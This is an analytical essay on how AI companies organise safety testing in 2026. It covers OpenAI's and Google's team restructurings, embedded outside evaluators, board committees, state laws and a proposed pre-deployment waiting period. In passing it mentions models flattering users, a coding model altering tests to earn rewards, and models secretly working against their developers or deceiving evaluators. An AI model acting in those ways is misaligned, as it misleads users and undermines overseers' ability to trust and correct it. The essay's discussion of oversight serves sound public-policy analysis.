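Zeff wrote in Wired in July that OpenAI's safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, its vice president of research. Glaese already led alignment, the work of making models do what their developers intend, and she became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head.

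Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the company was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles were much shorter, making safety work harder to coordinate than ever. He told Wired that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

This is a sensible response to a short schedule. A team that follows the model through training can start testing weeks sooner than one that waits for the finished model and has only the days before launch. But Chen treated the schedule as a given in the memo. Some models will need more testing than the schedule allows, even with an early start, and then somebody has to be willing to delay the launch.

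OpenAI's safety teams are now part of research, so the testers' manager is not the executive responsible for revenue. But research leaders also want their models released, and Glaese is now responsible both for research and for judging whether its results are safe.

Stan (2026) noted in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead for the second time in less than two years.

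### The disputed fate of the preparedness team

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm and designed ways to contain them. The newspaper said that senior staff in existing teams took over subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and that OpenAI described the change as streamlining ahead of a public share sale.

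Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that the leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Engadget apologised for its original story and wrote that it understood the only change to be that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed the team.

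Constantin (2026) compared the two accounts in *OpenAI preparedness team*. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report at that time. Both sides agree that separate leaders now handle separate dangers, but they disagree about whether those leaders still form a team.

It matters more whether anyone still considers all the dangers together. A model might be fairly good at both finding security flaws and improving AI systems, and someone who saw both results might worry more than a specialist who saw only one. Constantin's original article said that no single team now had the whole picture. OpenAI could reply that Jain has it, and that under its 2025 rules the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on severe risks before a release. But Jain has many other responsibilities, and Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the advisory group in 2025, left in July.

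Brockman defended the restructuring as a "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. Chen had made a similar case a month earlier.

Heidecke and Agarwal were among several people who left safety and ethics jobs at OpenAI that summer, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). These departures are weak evidence about the reporting structure, since business executives were also leaving. They can still weaken safety work in the short run, because a new head of safety may find it harder than a long-serving one to tell colleagues that they should delay a launch.

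### Google moves its responsibility team

Google planned to move an AI safety team into global affairs. The team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. Google scheduled the move for early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). The Wall Street Journal saw an internal email and message-board discussions about the plan, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*.

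Some team members feared that they would lose access to the Gemini developers' work and would no longer know which questions to ask. They also worried about the independence of their research. Several asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. Google said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

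Google had made the opposite argument in April 2024, when Pichai moved responsible-AI teams from Google Research into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He put others in a central Trust and Safety team that was expanding its testing. If being close to the models was valuable then, Google should be able to explain how the team will get the same information from another division.

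Moving testers away from developers doesn't make them independent. The global affairs division deals with governments and has an interest in how Google looks to them. A team there may find it awkward to publish a study showing that Gemini harms some of its users. The staff therefore had reason to fear that they would have less information about the models and a new manager with a stake in the findings. Google's other safety teams may make up for some of this. The accounts of staff fears came before the move, so they don't show that testing got worse.

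### The case for embedding safety staff

A safety researcher who works alongside the developers can object to a reward signal before the model trains on it. A tester who doesn't see the model until it is finished can recommend a filter, a delay or another round of training, but these are all more disruptive than changing the reward signal beforehand. For example, OpenAI's Model Behavior team raised doubts about the flattering GPT-4o update after the model had been trained and users had shown that they liked it.

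Embedded staff also know which problems to look for. Someone who knows that a coding model earned rewards for passing tests will check whether it changes the tests, which an outsider with a standard set of questions may not think to do. This knowledge is hard to pass on in a document because developers don't always know which details a tester needs.

Involving testers early also makes their objections easier to accept. If a tester finds a fault two months before launch, the team can fix it and keep the date. But two days before launch, when the company has briefed customers and journalists, finding the same fault starts an argument about whether to launch at all.

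### The case for independence

A tester whose manager has promised a launch date can feel pressure even without instructions. The tester knows that a clean result will please everyone and that an ambiguous one will mean extra work for colleagues. Over time, the team may start to treat frequent problems as normal.

Independent testers can also judge the company's risks as a whole. Staff embedded in a coding or biology team will study that team's area, but someone also needs to check whether the company's safeguards would all fail for the same reason. Independence also matters because a tester's right to say no is of little use if the person who hears the objection can also decide the tester's promotion.

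Changing who internal testers report to can't make them fully independent. AI companies commonly pay employees partly in shares, so a safety researcher may lose money if a launch is delayed, whoever their manager is.

An invented example shows how closeness and independence together can prevent more faults than either alone. Suppose embedded testers notice 80% of serious faults but get only half of those fixed before launch. They prevent 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the faults from reaching users. A separate team sees less and notices only 50%, but it gets 90% of those fixed, so it prevents 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%. With the embedded team's access, the separate team would notice 80% and prevent 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%.

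A company could also keep both original teams. If they missed faults independently, together they would prevent 1 − (0.6 × 0.55) = 67% of them. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a separate team often relies on tests that insiders designed and so misses the same faults. On these numbers, giving independent people better access prevents more faults than adding a second team that has little access.

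### What happened at NASA

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 while returning to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of foam from the fuel tank had hit its left wing soon after launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, concluded that NASA's organisational culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

NASA had committed to launching an important section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers had a screensaver that counted down to the date. In October 2002, foam had broken off and hit part of the shuttle's launch equipment, but NASA kept flying while it investigated. The Board found that the 2004 date had influenced many decisions before Columbia's last flight, and thought it might have affected how managers handled the foam.

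While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked three times for pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. Safety staff attended mission meetings but did little to raise the engineers' concerns. The safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for their funding and could not do detailed analyses of their own.

The Board recommended an independent technical authority, funded by NASA headquarters, with "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost". Only this authority could waive technical requirements. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and check for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch.

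The Columbia accident supports part of each argument. The engineers who saw the danger worked closely with the shuttle, so a distant safety office would probably have known less. But the engineers still did not get the pictures they wanted. They needed someone who could order an investigation without having to worry about the next launch.

NASA set up an engineering and safety centre that could run its own tests. It also gave technical authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to specialists outside the shuttle programme's chain of command. In 2006 NASA passed much of this authority to the engineering directors at its field centres, who were also separate from the programme managers.

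In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned some of the foam on its tank. Michael Griffin, who ran NASA, decided to launch anyway, reasoning that the crew could shelter in the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Neither official appealed, and Discovery returned safely in July.

That was an improvement on 2003, even though Griffin overruled the objections. The officials stated their view formally, Griffin had to answer it, and the public knew about the disagreement before the launch. By contrast, the public learned the details of the Model Behavior team's doubts from journalists months after OpenAI released the GPT-4o update. But one safe flight doesn't show that Griffin was right, and the independent officials still lacked the final say.

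An AI company may also face a competitor about to release a better product, which NASA did not face with the shuttle. The company's leaders may therefore find it harder to accept an objection that loses them customers, which is a reason to want some of the objectors outside the company.

### A board committee that can halt a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee formally has the power to stop a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, explains that the committee belongs to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and has a duty only to the nonprofit's mission. When the company's directors decide on safety, they are not allowed to consider shareholders' financial interests. The group is sceptical about how this works in practice, writing that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval.

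Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who chaired the committee, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could delay a release until OpenAI met certain conditions. Because he declined to say whether it had ever done so, outsiders can't tell whether this power is a real check on releases.

A committee of directors also depends on staff to tell it about problems, so it can't act on a tester's objection if that objection gets no further than the tester's manager. The committee would be more useful if safety staff could take objections directly to it and if OpenAI published how often the committee had delayed a release.

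### Outside evaluators with desks inside

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators continuing access comparable to an employee's. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

By mid-October, six employees of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had begun work at Anthropic with company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. METR publishes its results, and Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto a report. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which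 specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

METR's policy has been to take no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to their models. The policy removes the most obvious financial pressure, but METR still needs the companies' cooperation.

Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives them. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

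Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published the terms, which at least established that METR could publish without the company's approval. But METR lacks a regulator's powers. Bank supervisors can order a bank to change, and the bank can't dismiss them if it dislikes their findings. METR can only inform the public and hope that embarrassment has some effect. Still, the field is so small that most people who understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them probably know someone who builds them. Requiring evaluators to have no social ties to developers could leave a company with evaluators who don't know what to look for.

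OpenAI's assessors work on narrower assignments. Six people from Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, are spending four months at the company. They will examine training, internal tests, the use of models inside OpenAI and whether monitoring a model's reasoning would reveal a problem, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI agreed that they could publicly explain the limits on their work. Readers can't tell how much a favourable report means unless they know what the assessors could not see.

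Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and reward hacking. Transluce is one of three assessors, along with METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. OpenAI set rules for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

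Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the pilot fell short of Sam Altman's 12 September pledge to match Anthropic's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting a weaker commitment it had made to the White House. Mowshowitz hoped the pilot would be a step towards fulfilling Altman's pledge.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the final version of a model do so too late. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it does embedded evaluations itself, but the breach at Hugging Face supports it, since the OpenAI model involved was still unreleased.

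Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that embedding evaluators may not achieve much if their findings "carry little weight in actual decisions". It proposes that a company state specific safety claims and that evaluators publicly confirm or reject each one. The company could still launch after a rejection, but it would have to do so openly, as Griffin did in 2006.

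### The White House deadlines and state laws

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported on 3 December in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The deadlines come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments the companies signed in September.

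Most of these companies already have safety teams, so the effect will depend on what those teams are allowed to do. A company could meet the deadline with a team that reports to the head of product. The standards would be more useful if they specified who the team reports to, and who hears its objections when that person disagrees with the team.

Three states have gone further than voluntary promises:

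- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and generally gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies with over $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).
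- Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These duties mostly make it harder for a company to hide a problem or ignore its own rules. None of them requires an official to approve a model before its release. Whistleblower protection may help safety staff most, because it lets testers report a danger elsewhere if their manager ignores it.

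A fine of $1 million is small for the companies concerned. In the earlier example, a week's delay cost $100 million, so such a fine would hardly affect how long a company tests. The publicity might matter more, especially to a company with public shareholders.

An auditor that a company chooses and pays has a reason to keep its client happy. Financial auditors have the same problem, and governments deal with it through professional standards, liability and outside inspection of the auditors. AI auditing has much less of this oversight so far. If auditors check a company only against its own framework, the company can pass the audit by following weak rules.

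| Arrangement | Who can stop a release | Who can publish | Who pays | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board committee | The committee, formally | OpenAI | OpenAI | Outsiders can't see whether it has used its power |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, subject to redactions | Anthropic supplies space and equipment; METR's policy is to take no fee | METR can't require any change |
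| Assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | The assessors, subject to redactions and delays | OpenAI supplies the workplace | Anything outside the agreed scope or after the pilots end |
| White House Accord | The company | Depends on each company and its auditor | The company | No legal penalty for falling short |
| State laws | The company | The company publishes its framework | The company | No official approval; only Illinois requires audits |

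### Amodei's waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes giving the government more power. Frontier companies would have to carry out risk assessments and accept outside testing and embedded evaluators, and the government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under the plan a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

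The wait would apply to work inside the company, whereas most safety rules concern release. Suppose a company produces a much stronger model every six months and needs each one to begin work on the next. A 60-day wait would lengthen the cycle by a third, so the company would produce 1.5 such models a year instead of two. A 90-day wait would lengthen it by about half and reduce the number to 1.3. In practice the company would lose less time, because its researchers could keep working with the older model.

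Two or three months is also far longer than the few days some OpenAI testers reportedly had in 2025. But the wait would only postpone the danger unless somebody used the time to test the model and could extend the wait after a bad result. The proposed power to block training might allow such an extension.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The term means regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. An established company can afford assessments and lawyers more easily than a new one, and Anthropic, which has the strongest public model, would benefit if the rules kept competitors out.

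The objection is strongest against requirements that cost every company about the same, regardless of size. A high revenue threshold, like New York's, would reduce that problem. The objection is weaker against the waiting period, which would apply first to whichever company built a much stronger model and would give its rivals time to catch up. Anthropic's motives are a good reason for someone else to write the details, such as what counts as "much stronger", but they don't settle whether the wait would reduce the risk.

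### The antitrust suit

Companies that fear losing their lead by waiting alone could agree to wait together, but competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that their leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement.

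Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to let companies discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The subscribers' concern is reasonable in general, because companies could use safety as an excuse to release fewer improvements or keep prices high. But public statements fall far short of proving an agreement, and US law usually protects competitors who jointly ask the government for new rules. Even a weak suit may make lawyers nervous about calls between rival safety teams. A legally required wait would largely avoid the problem, since the companies would not need a private agreement.

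### Models that stay inside the company

The power to stop a model's release doesn't cover the company's own use of the model. OpenAI acknowledged this issue in August, when it said it was strengthening safeguards at every stage of training. But the company had decided on its own to pause some training that summer, and it didn't need any outside body's agreement before training resumed.

Some of the new arrangements do cover how companies develop and use models internally. OpenAI's board committee oversees development as well as release, and Apollo's team is studying internal use during its four months there. California requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of those risks, but the state does not have to publish the summaries.

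Outsiders have also begun to study how much internal models speed up a company's own research, the process that Amodei's waiting period is meant to slow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out three weeks after Anthropic announced its evaluators' new access. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

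Anthropic's reason is fair, since publishing research methods could speed up the race that evaluators are supposed to make safer. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about it. So readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where another expert might disagree. A second evaluator, or a government office with the right to see the full evidence, could check that judgement without making Anthropic's methods public.
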